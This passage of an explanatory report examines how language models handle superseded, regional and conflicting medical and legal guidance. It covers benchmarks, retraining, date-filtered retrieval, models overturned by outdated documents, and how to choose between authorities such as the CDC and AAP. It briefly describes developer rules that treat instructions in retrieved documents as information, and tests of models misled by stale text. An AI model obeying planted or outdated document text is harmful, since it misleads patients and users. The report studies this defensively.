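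DriftMedQA measures whether a model detects incorrect details. The researchers made up the altered advice, so a model that endorses it generally isn't recalling an old guideline. This gives them control, because they know exactly what they changed. Real revisions can show that a model has kept an old recommendation, but they differ in age, wording and how well known they are, so it's harder to tell why the model kept it.

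An invented error can also turn out to be an official standard somewhere. One of the paper's examples changes a fasting glucose range from 100–110 to 110–125 milligrams per decilitre. The World Health Organization uses 110–125 to define impaired fasting glucose, a warning sign of diabetes, as American guidance did until 2003. A model that endorsed that range might be recalling a real standard from another issuing body or an earlier edition.

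### Updating the model through further training

Developers can try to replace old guidance by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, but early results were poor. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested commercial fine-tuning services from companies such as OpenAI and Google. When researchers used them to update existing knowledge, including medical guidelines, the models answered only 19% of new questions about the updates correctly on average. *MedGUIDE* (2025) found that most models improved only marginally after further training on 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American group of cancer centres whose guidelines many oncologists use.

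Wu and colleagues tried preference training, which rewards a model for endorsing the current recommendation over the altered one. They continued until the models got all 195 pairs right, then tested them on the patient scenarios. Before training, Llama-3-8B endorsed both contradictory recommendations in 45% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one. Training reduced this only to 43%, so memorising a rule evidently didn't ensure that the model would apply it to a patient. Adding relevant guideline text to the prompt as well reduced it to 26%.

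#### Training on contrasts

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* whether the form of the training questions matters. They showed Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, current NCCN recommendations. Whenever it rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred and had it explain the difference. They then turned these contrasts into four kinds of training question. In the most successful kind, the extended matching question, several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so the model has to work out which recommendation fits each patient.

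The researchers tested the results on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cancer cases from American registry data. For each case, the model must work out the stage, or how far the cancer has spread, under current rules. The researchers also used HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions, to check whether an update had damaged the model's wider abilities.

| Qwen3-4B after | Correct stage | HealthBench Professional |
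|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Short-answer questions | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Questions with several correct options | 61.7% | 0.243 |
| Fill-in-the-blank questions | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |
| Basic retrieval, no retraining | 59.6% | 0.177 |

Knowledge editing aims to change particular facts without affecting the rest of the model, but in this test it seriously harmed performance elsewhere. RECIPE, an editing method, came close to the best method on staging but cut the model's score on clinicians' questions by more than half. Retrieval, which adds guideline passages to the prompt, also lowered that score.

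The gain from matching questions is real but may have little to do with superseded guidance. The model may simply have become better at staging cancer. The "old" answer in each contrast was whatever the model had wrongly preferred, which need not have come from an earlier edition. Accuracy also rose by similar amounts where the staging rules had changed often (7.9 points) and where they had changed less (6.3 points). If the training had mainly replaced outdated rules, accuracy should have risen much more where the rules had changed often.

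A successful update can also lower a model's score on an older test. Huang and colleagues had experts check two parts of MedGUIDE and found that 92.2% of the liver cancer answers still agreed with the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer answers did. After Qwen3-4B was trained on matching questions, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer and fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer. Part of that fall may have come from up-to-date answers being marked wrong. But a model that followed the latest guideline perfectly would score around 44%, so Qwen3-4B also missed questions whose answers hadn't changed.

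### Results from newer models

The main models in these tests, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, now have successors. Huang and colleagues ran several later models on SEER-Bench without updating them, and they still got about a third of the cases wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 staged 67.3% of cases correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. The retrained Qwen3-4B nearly matched GPT-5.4 on staging but scored less than half as high on clinicians' questions.

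The lung cancer questions give a less obvious sign that newer models retain old guidance. Only 43.8% of the original answers are still right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85.1% of the original answers and GPT-5.4 matched 82.1%. Gemini must therefore have given a superseded answer to at least 41% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 to at least 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 matched only 50.6%. Memory of old guidelines may not fully explain the high scores. MedGUIDE has been public since 2025, so the models could have learned its answers in training, and some questions may not offer the current treatment as an option.

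*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6, on 1,709 revisions extracted from TempoMed's series of guidelines. Each model was given both the old recommendation and text from the new guideline. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 recognised 98.0% of the revisions and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but included every important part of the change in only 77.9%. GPT-5 graded the answers slightly more generously than two clinicians who checked a sample of 300.

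These errors show which revisions are hardest for models to apply, but not what the models remembered from training, because the old recommendation was in the prompt. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 3.0% of cases where the new guideline added a recommendation, but in 10.6% where it extended an existing one to more patients. Instructing it to put the new text first reduced the overall rate from 5.9% to 4.3%. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline extended its drug recommendation to low-risk adults whose pressure stays high. A model given that guideline could therefore still give the 45-year-old in Boston the 2017 advice.

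## What search and supplied documents change

Retraining has had mixed results, so developers usually leave the model's weights unchanged and supply current text with the question. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

Suppose a landlord in Germany gives a tenant notice, and on 20 February 2025 the tenant objects by email because he can't find another flat. Until the end of 2024, the German Civil Code required a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. The example comes from Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*. A careful retrieval system would take five steps:

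1. Form a query. The model turns the message into search terms, such as "form of tenant's objection to termination", and notes the country and the date of the email.
2. Find documents. Software searches the web or a fixed collection for matching passages.
3. Filter them. The software drops passages from other countries, from bodies with no authority over the question, and from versions that weren't in force on 20 February 2025.
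4. Pass on the text. The remaining passages go into the prompt.
5. Answer. The model applies the passages to the facts and cites the section and version.

In its basic form, which *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes, RAG goes straight from the second step to the fourth.

### Why relevance isn't enough

Search software often converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the time limit is almost equally similar to both versions, so the ranking can't separate them.

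Search can also return guidance from the wrong country. "Should a 45-year-old with a blood pressure of 134/84 take tablets?" matches the American guideline about as well as the English one, and small differences in wording may decide which ranks first. Systems that track document versions can do much better when documents change. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that one such system, VersionRAG, scored 90% on a test about changing documents, compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

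To filter documents, the software needs a record for each one. For a legal provision, *Deterministic Legal Agents* mentions the dates on which it was valid, any amendment or repeal, the larger part of the law that sets its scope, and the legislative event that produced its wording. A similar record works for guidelines:

| Field | German Civil Code, section 574b (current) | American blood pressure guideline (2017) |
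|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | German federal legislature | AHA, ACC and partner societies |
| Jurisdiction | Germany | United States |
| Force | Binding | Advisory |
| Scope | Tenants' objections to a landlord's notice | High blood pressure in adults |
| Applies from | 1 January 2025 | November 2017 |
| Applies until | No end date yet | August 2025 |
| Related versions | Replaces the version requiring a signed letter | Replaced by the 2025 edition |
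| Source of the text | Where and when the software obtained it | Where and when the software obtained it |

Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into passages, so each passage needs its own copy of the document's record, including country and date. A paragraph that recommends drugs for blood pressure above 140/90 may not mention its country. Some documents, such as NICE's hypertension guideline, contain recommendations from many different years, so each recommendation needs its own date.

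### Filtering German law by date

Prior and colleagues tested this kind of filter on 312 questions about German statutes. Some questions depended on amendments made after the models' training cutoffs, while others described older events governed by a superseded version of the law.

The system picked out the date in the question, had the model name the relevant statute, and removed every version of it that wasn't in force on that date. It then found the relevant sections either by embedding similarity or by having the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often the models reached the right legal outcome, with ranges covering the two ways of finding sections.

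| Model | Memory only | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Law amended after the cutoff* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5–87.0% |
| *Older version governs, one provision* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8–81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.2–50.4% |

The memory-only scores are a poor baseline because the prompt instructed models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to decline if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of its 113 questions.

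With web search, the models scored 20 to 24 points lower on events before late October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of a statute. The researchers' own system also became substantially less accurate when they removed its date filter. The choice between embeddings and a table of contents made little difference.

These conditions favoured the filter. The questions came from the same database that the system searched, so the right version was always there. They also stated their dates clearly, whereas a real tenant might write "just after Christmas".

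### Local and revised guidance in medicine

Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google Research ran the most complete medical test. They used *BMJ Best Practice*, a British reference work that summarises guidelines in one article, called a monograph, for each condition. Some monographs have both a US and an International edition.

A Gemini model compared the two editions on 82 topics and listed differences that would change what a doctor does, such as a diagnostic threshold or a first-choice drug. After an automated check, the model turned these differences into 731 pairs of cases, each with the same patient in the United States and in another country. The earlier statin example, about a 46-year-old woman with diabetes, is one of these pairs.

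For revised guidance, the researchers compared US monographs from December 2025 with those from September 2026. Of 283 revised topics, 140 had changed in substance, and these produced 630 cases. One case involves a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year risk of 8.4%. The earlier guidance recommended starting drugs at a risk of 10%, so he would have received only lifestyle advice. The current threshold is 7.5%, so he should get drugs as well.

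Seven Gemini models answered every case five times in each of four conditions. In the first condition, they had only the case, including the country for the regional cases. In the second, they wrote search queries and received the top two Google results for each. In the third, they received the right edition of the monograph. In the fourth, they received the wrong one, either the other region's or the superseded edition. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the answers on four levels, from acceptable to a major deviation. The table shows adherence, the share of answers at the top level, averaged across the models. Several figures come from adding or subtracting the changes that the researchers reported.

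| What the model received | US cases | International cases | Revised guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 69.2% | 58.1% | 70.9% |
| Web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 75.5% |
| The right edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
| The wrong edition | Below the first row | Below the first row | Below the first row |

Search raised scores by 4.2 points on International cases and 4.6 points on revised guidance. US scores barely changed (−0.4 points), probably because the models already knew American practice well. Giving models the right edition helped far more, adding 18.9 points on International cases and 15.0 on revised guidance. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return American and older pages. Search tools also had mixed effects on TempoMed-Bench.

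Patients outside the United States would get acceptable advice far more often with the right edition than with search (77.0% against 62.3%). The gap between US and International cases shrank from 11.1 points to about 6.5 with search and 5.4 with the right edition. Those two gaps are close because the right edition improved the US answers too.

Even with the right edition, almost a quarter of International answers did not get the top grade. One reason may be that the International edition draws on British, European, Oceanian and American guidelines, so a model may still have to find the passage that fits the patient's country.

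The study covers only the smaller Gemini models, Flash and Flash Lite. *BMJ Best Practice* is one publisher's interpretation of the guidelines, mainly for rich countries. Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the answers, which could favour answers in Gemini's own style.

The researchers calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings of 200 AI-written treatment plans, and it agreed with the physicians on 89% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the physicians rated 79% of the plans acceptable, and a grader that always gave the top mark would have agreed with them that often. The physicians also saw the grader's first rating before giving their own, and the researchers tuned the grader on the same 200 plans. None of those plans came from the regional or revised cases. I expect these problems to distort the absolute scores more than the differences between conditions,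 since the same grader marked everything.

### When supplied text contradicts memory

Every model did worse with the wrong edition than with no document. In some cases, then, a model that would have answered well from memory followed the wrong document instead. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the term "context-memory conflict" for a clash between supplied text and what a model learned in training.

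A developer can't simply teach the model to rely on what it learned in training over a supplied document, because a hospital wants it to follow the local protocol even where the two conflict. The neuroradiology models improved when researchers attached the guideline because they followed it over what they had learned. But a model that follows supplied documents will also follow incorrect ones.

How readily models abandon a memorised answer depends on the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments that seem to disagree. In one, models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed fluent, coherent counter-evidence 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A superseded guideline is well written, comes from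 a real authority and used to be right, so it should be among the most persuasive kinds of wrong evidence.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short statement of the old recommendation and counted how often the answer became wrong.

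The old text overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model when the prompt didn't tell them to trust the document. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Companies often give similar instructions to stop a model from making things up. Both models followed text stating the current recommendation in 97–100% of trials, so they could use documents but weren't good at identifying which ones still applied.

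Despite its better knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. The documents were much shorter than real guidelines, which might contain clues to their age or make the old recommendation less prominent.

#### Dates and end dates

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. For 50 reversals, they showed models the same old text and changed only the date of the question, so that the text was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers changed little. When the researchers added the date on which the old recommendation stopped applying, the largest Qwen model changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

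Given only a publication date, the model has to work out whether anything has replaced the document, which it often can't do from the document alone. This is a strong argument for including an "applies until" date in the record and showing it to the model.

Ranking newer documents higher is an easier fix. When each search returned one current and two outdated documents, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated text to the top. Even with correct dates, this method fails where an older edition is in force. In Pennsylvania, for example, it would rank the 2026 electrical code above the 2020 edition that the state enforces.

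### Why short extracts beat full guidelines

A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and a model can apply a rule meant for somebody else. Bergamaschi and colleagues measured this on a separate set of 3,200 US cases by giving models either the full monograph or a structured extract of the relevant part, such as the treatment options.

| Model | No document | Full monograph | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
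| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71.6% | 77.5% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 92.4% | 96.2% |

In one case, a patient had back pain with foot weakness, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. Gemini 3.8 Flash usually ordered the scan when given the extract, but when given the full monograph it usually delayed or declined the scan, following the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

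Extracts can also leave out something the patient needs. For a patient with Crohn's disease and an infected fistula, the extract on diagnostic tests led the model to order the right scans but miss the antibiotics, which were covered in the treatment section.

The test probably overstates the advantage of extracts, because the researchers wrote the cases from them, so each extract was certain to cover the point at issue. A real system has to choose the passage itself. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five monographs by title, it scored 88.9% with full text and 91.3% with extracts. It found the right monograph for 97.3% of treatment questions, where the condition was usually known, but for only 56.1% of cases that asked what the condition was. Allowing more than three monographs helped little, because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant.

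The researchers didn't test extracts on the regional or revised cases. An extract might help in those cases by removing other countries' rules, but only if whoever prepares it keeps the country and dates attached.

### Getting hold of the right text

Sometimes the right document exists but software can't get it. Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive 87 official medical pages automatically and succeeded with 39. The other 48 blocked automated retrieval or were unavailable at the time. Older versions can be even harder to get. Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial texts.

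Paywalls are another barrier. Elfie's *Evidence Sources & Methodology* describes a search tool for doctors that leaves out some specialist societies' guidelines until it has the commercial licences those societies require. A search can then return a free foreign guideline instead of the local one. A tool that reads only the free part of a paywalled page may also get the summary without the exceptions.

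#### How one clinical tool chooses sources by country

Heidi Evidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions with citations, has a region setting. Its maker, Heidi, says it is meant to put sources from the user's region first and may use international ones if it finds no local guidance. It first retrieves a broad set of sources, then narrows them to the most relevant and highest-quality ones.

The available sources differ by country. For example, subscribers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom can add *BMJ Best Practice*, while Vidal, a drug reference, covers Germany, France and Spain. A clinic can upload its own protocols, and its administrator can set a default region for everyone. According to Heidi, doctors in the UK and EU can also change the guideline region without changing their account region, so a doctor in Leeds could look up American advice for a patient who is moving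 to Boston.

A fixed region suits doctors better than users of a general chatbot, because a doctor and patient are usually in the same health system. Lawyers more often handle matters from elsewhere, so they choose a jurisdiction, down to the region or state, when they ask a question in the legal research tool Vincent, as vLex's *Ask a Research Question* describes.

Heidi Evidence relies more on the doctor to check the edition. Heidi says an expected guideline may be missing because the region's collection lacks it, it needs a separate licence, or it has several editions. The company advises anyone who suspects an outdated answer to check the publication date and version in the citation. That helps only a doctor who knows which edition is current, because a guideline's publication date doesn't change when a newer edition replaces it.

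## Which authority to follow when several apply

A model's search can return two documents that cover the right country and date but disagree, and the model then needs a way to choose between them. In February 2026, for example, the official advice to American parents differed on whether a two-month-old needed the rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, advised parents to decide with their doctor, while the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for American children's doctors, recommended the vaccine for babies in general.

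### Authority over actions and authority over beliefs

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of authority. A practical authority can create requirements for how people act. British employers owe four weeks' notice after four years' service because Parliament set that figure. A theoretical authority gives people a reason to believe something. If the AAP reports that the rotavirus vaccine prevents severe diarrhoea, parents should believe it because the AAP is likely to know, although its report doesn't make the claim true.

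The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base the decision on the reasons that already apply to them, and they should then act on the decision instead of weighing those reasons themselves. In Raz's view, an authority is legitimate for a person if following it would help them act on the reasons that apply to them better than judging each case alone would.

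On this account, authority varies by subject and by person. Raz notes that an expert pharmacologist may not have to defer to the government on drug safety, but should still drive on the side of the road the government chose. So it makes little sense to ask whether the CDC outranks the AAP in general. The CDC could have authority over what a federal programme buys but be less reliable than the AAP on what a vaccine does.

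Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's word should replace a person's own reasons for belief, the way an arbitrator's decision replaces their reasons for action. Linda Zagzebski argues that it should. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who sets aside all their own evidence can't notice when the expert is badly wrong. She prefers to treat experts as advisers.

The CDC's November 2025 rewrite of its web page on vaccines and autism supports Lackey. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* reports that a government spokesman defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science", although years of research had found no conclusive evidence that vaccines cause autism. A model that let the official page replace everything else it had learned would have changed its answer without any new finding to justify it. But a model that trusts its own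 reading of the evidence over every guideline is setting its own standard, and models still make many mistakes about medicine. It should give an expert body's view heavy weight and depart from it only for a strong reason.

### One question can have three authorities

"Does my baby need this vaccine?" could mean at least three things, and a different authority settles each.

| What the parent may be asking | Who settles it in the United States | Kind of authority |
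|---|---|---|
| What must I do? | The state, which sets vaccine requirements for schools | Practical |
| What is best for my child? | Whoever judges the evidence most reliably, applied by a doctor who knows the child | Theoretical |
| What will be covered? | Federal law and the insurer, mostly by reference to an expert panel's recommendations | Practical, but over the payer |

Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) reports that every state allows medical exemptions from school vaccine requirements, and all but California, Connecticut, Maine and New York also allow religious ones. A parent in Maine and a parent in Ohio can therefore have different duties, whatever the CDC and the AAP recommend.

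Coverage depends largely on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC. According to Science News' *Eroding access to childhood vaccines jeopardizes health for all*, the panel's recommendations determine which vaccines private insurance must pay for and which are free through the federal Vaccines for Children programme, which covers about half of American children. A CDC recommendation is therefore advisory for parents, but it can legally require insurers to pay for a vaccine.

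The same three questions come up in other fields. An electrician in Pennsylvania must follow the 2020 electrical code. A homeowner there who wants the safest wiring may prefer the protections in the 2026 edition, where the older code permits them, and the home insurer may set its own conditions.

### Eight simple ranking rules

Giving priority to the legally binding rule protects users from fines and failed inspections, and it leaves public decisions to institutions that voters can influence. But this approach fails on questions of fact. In 2012 a court in Rimini, Italy, awarded compensation to a family after accepting that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused their child's autism. An appeal court overturned the decision in 2015. Until then, the judgment determined who owed the family money, but it was never good evidence about what causes autism.

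A model could instead follow the authority the user names. Someone who asks what NICE recommends may be studying for a British exam or checking a letter from a doctor in Leeds, and should get NICE's advice. But people sometimes name an authority by mistake. A tenant in Texas might ask about a British notice period they heard about in a video, though British law has no force in Texas. Others name whichever body agrees with them. The model can use the named authority to decide what to look up, but that authority may not apply to the user's situation.

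The organisation that deploys the model may also name an authority. A hospital is responsible for its patients and knows its own scanners, drug stocks and staff, so it has good reason to require its own protocol. The case for following the organisation's choice is weaker when the organisation profits from the answer. For example, an insurer's chatbot might answer "Do I need this scan?" using only the insurer's payment policy.

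Preferring local standards to foreign ones makes sense because local committees consider local drugs, equipment and antibiotic resistance. But this doesn't help where the local body has issued no guideline, as in Italy and Romania for some of the colorectal cancer cases described earlier. It can also do harm where the local guideline is years out of date and a neighbouring country has a sound recent one.

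The newest standard usually reflects the most evidence, and a body that revises its guideline normally wants people to stop using the old one. But the newest edition may not be in force, and this reasoning applies only to standards from the same body. For example, the later of the two European blood pressure guidelines didn't replace the earlier one, which came from a different society.

Following the strongest evidence is the natural rule for theoretical authority, and it protects users when an official body changes its advice for political reasons. It can't determine a notice period, because no study can establish one. In medicine, it often leaves more than one option open. The committees behind the American and European blood pressure guidelines read the same trial, so a model that picks between them on "the evidence" is choosing whose priorities to apply.

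Following the most cautious standard is appealing because some errors can do more harm than others. If two sources give different deadlines for a legal claim, filing by the earlier one is safe under both. A thicker cable will often satisfy two editions of an electrical code. The rule works in these cases because a single action satisfies every standard. It doesn't settle how much to treat high blood pressure, because a doctor worried about strokes would treat more and one worried about kidney injury would treat less.

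Finally, a model could follow the majority. The best argument comes from a result in probability, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose five expert bodies each have a 70% chance of reaching the right answer on a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If four of the bodies copy the fifth, the figure stays at 70%. Guideline committees read the same trials and one another's documents, so the true benefit of following the majority lies somewhere between the results for full copying and full independence. A majority of countries also can't decide what the law is in any one country.

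### Which combinations work

None of the eight rules works alone, but several work together once the model has identified the question.

When the question is "What must I do?", the model should follow the rule that is legally binding in the governing jurisdiction, in the edition in force. It doesn't need to apply "local before foreign" or "newest" separately, because finding the binding rule already settles both. Evidence matters only if the rule refers to it, as when a safety law requires whatever current science recommends.

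To answer "What will be covered?", the model needs the payer's terms and any law that overrides them. A guideline is relevant only if the terms or the law refer to it.

"What is best for me?" is the hardest question. The model can sensibly start with the guideline of the expert body in the user's own health system, because that body has weighed the evidence against local conditions. The model should look further if the body hasn't covered the problem, if its guideline is out of date, or if it has departed from the evidence without explaining why. The majority rule is useful here as a warning, because a body that disagrees with the others may still be right but should have a reason. For example, the American blood pressure committee could point to a large trial when it adopted its unusual threshold.

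The best advice also depends on what the law allows. A North American with repeated urinary infections gains little from advice to take MV140, a vaccine that regulators there haven't approved. When the lawful options are about equally good and one satisfies every standard, the model can choose that one as the more cautious option.

When the user or the deploying organisation names an authority, that mostly determines which question the model should answer. A nurse who asks for the hospital's protocol should get it. But if she then asks whether the protocol is good medicine, the hospital can't settle the answer by instruction.

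A serious objection is that this approach gives the model too much discretion, because it must decide when an official body has "departed from the evidence". A stricter test reduces this danger by letting the model depart from the official body only when other expert bodies disagree with it and no new evidence explains the official body's change. Even then, somebody at the AI company has to decide which bodies count as expert, and a mistake would affect every user.

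It can also be unclear which type of question a user is asking. A parent who asks "Is my son supposed to have a hepatitis B shot?" could be asking about school rules or health. The model can usually answer both questions in two sentences, which is quicker than asking which one the parent meant.

### What developers' published rules cover

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), contains a detailed ranking of authorities, but it ranks instructions to the model rather than official standards.

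OpenAI's Model Spec puts fixed "root" rules first, followed by system rules from OpenAI, instructions from the developer who builds an application, requests from the user, and finally guidelines that context can override. Search results and quoted documents have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The model can therefore use a clinical guideline retrieved by a search tool to inform its answer, but shouldn't treat the text as instructions to itself. This ranking covers what philosophers call practical authority, or whose instructions to follow, and doesn't settle whether the model should believe the CDC or the AAP.

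The Model Spec also includes a version of the "newest" rule, in which a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. This suits a conversation, where a later instruction usually means the same person has changed their mind, but it doesn't suit a choice between standards from two issuing bodies.

OpenAI sets two limits on localising ChatGPT and its other consumer products. Localisation may override only the lowest level of rules, except where the company must comply with the law. The company also promises to be open when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially if human rights are at stake. These limits govern how OpenAI adapts its products to a country, but they don't specify which country's blood pressure threshold a model should give someone who hasn't said where they live.

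The document's section on objectivity comes closest to a rule for contested facts. Its guidance is for the assistant to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to give each view attention in proportion to its factual and scientific support. But it doesn't cover how to judge reliability when two official bodies contradict each other.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how far Claude should trust Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. It says Claude should treat instructions found in documents and search results as information, not as commands. Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, but state plainly what the evidence clearly shows, even when that is unwelcome. A business may restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users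 what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

Neither document ranks governments, professional societies and standards organisations, or covers guidance that a court has suspended. There are good reasons not to publish a ranking. One that put the AAP above the CDC would make a private company the judge between them for hundreds of millions of people, and it would need revising whenever a court ruled or a committee changed. But even without a published ranking, models' training leads them to favour some bodies over others, and users can't see which.

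Gaps in such documents seem to produce inconsistent behaviour. In a stress test of model specifications published in 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios that required trading off one legitimate value against another, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Where disagreement was high, the specifications were more likely to have problems, such as principles that conflict or leave too much to interpretation. The researchers tested conflicts between values, not official standards, so their figures don't show how often models would disagree over a vaccine schedule. But a model choosing between the CDC and the AAP has even less written guidance than one weighing helpfulness against caution.

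OpenAI's market argument for letting developers set most of the rules is that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers to competitors. This works for a shopping assistant but is much weaker for an employer's benefits chatbot or a government's official one, because users may have no real alternative.

### The American dispute over childhood vaccines

On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11, by the count in CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment calling for fewer* (other counts start from 18 diseases). It moved some of the rest to shared clinical decision-making, in which the doctor and parents decide for each child. According to AJMC (2026), that category includes the vaccines for hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus, meningococcal disease, influenza and COVID-19. The AAP kept its own schedule,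 which covers 18 diseases.

#### The reasons each side gave

The administration argued mainly that other countries recommend fewer vaccines. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a comparison with "peer, developed countries", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). According to Infection Control Today (2026), officials also argued that a shorter schedule would still protect children from the most serious diseases while improving public confidence and uptake. They promised that insurance would still cover every vaccine the CDC had recommended.

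The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) bases its own schedule on an ongoing review of the latest scientific data for each vaccine, according to *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026). The AAP and other medical groups also went to court.

Comparing the schedule with other countries' is reasonable, but it supports the cut only in part. Denmark has a much shorter list, but the United Kingdom routinely offers children vaccines against rotavirus, hepatitis B, meningococcal disease and influenza, four of the six that the CDC moved to individual decisions. A country's list also depends on its health system. A country that tests nearly every pregnant woman for hepatitis B and reliably follows up the results can more safely skip the dose at birth than one where some women get no care before delivery.

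#### What the evidence supports about the vaccines

The evidence strongly favours the longer schedule on safety. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to split up MMR vaccine* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that the schedule in place before Trump's second term endangered children's health, including by causing autism. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, cites many comprehensive reviews that found the schedule safe and effective.

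The benefit lost under a shorter schedule is harder to measure, because it depends on how many parents would skip a vaccine. A study described in ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* simulated 3.6 million babies born in 2026 over 20 years. It compared three policies for babies whose mothers had tested negative for hepatitis B.

| Policy | Change in chronic infections | Still unprotected at age 20 |
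|---|---|---|
| First dose at birth for all | Baseline | 232,000 |
| First dose delayed to at least two months | +19% | 474,000 |
| Shared decision-making | +83% | 1.8 million |

The last figure is half of all the babies, so the 83% estimate depends on a forecast that very many families would go without protection if doctors stopped routinely recommending the vaccine. If most parents accepted it anyway, the harm would be much smaller. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, since none of the alternatives prevented more infections than the dose at birth.

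Officials' claim about public confidence is a forecast too. A shorter list might lead hesitant parents to accept the remaining vaccines, but it might also lead them to think the dropped ones were never needed.

#### The position in court and in the states

Federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cut on 16 March 2026 (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, Reuters). He also set aside earlier votes by ACIP, including one that weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B, and barred 13 of its members from serving. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had replaced all 17 previous members, and Murphy found that this broke a law requiring such committees to be balanced.

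The administration appealed only the block on the 13 members. Appeals court judges questioned that part of the order at a hearing on 6 October. By then the panel hadn't met since the March ruling. If the government wins, the members could return, but the Arizona Public Health Association (2026) points out that the January schedule would not come back automatically. The panel would have to repeat the process of changing the recommendations.

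President Trump issued executive orders on the vaccine schedule in May and August. The August order calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once they exist in the United States, and for separate visits for each vaccine as far as possible. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) explains that neither order could change the schedule. Only the CDC director can change it, after an open meeting of a lawfully constituted ACIP. Until then, the schedule remains as it was before June 2025.

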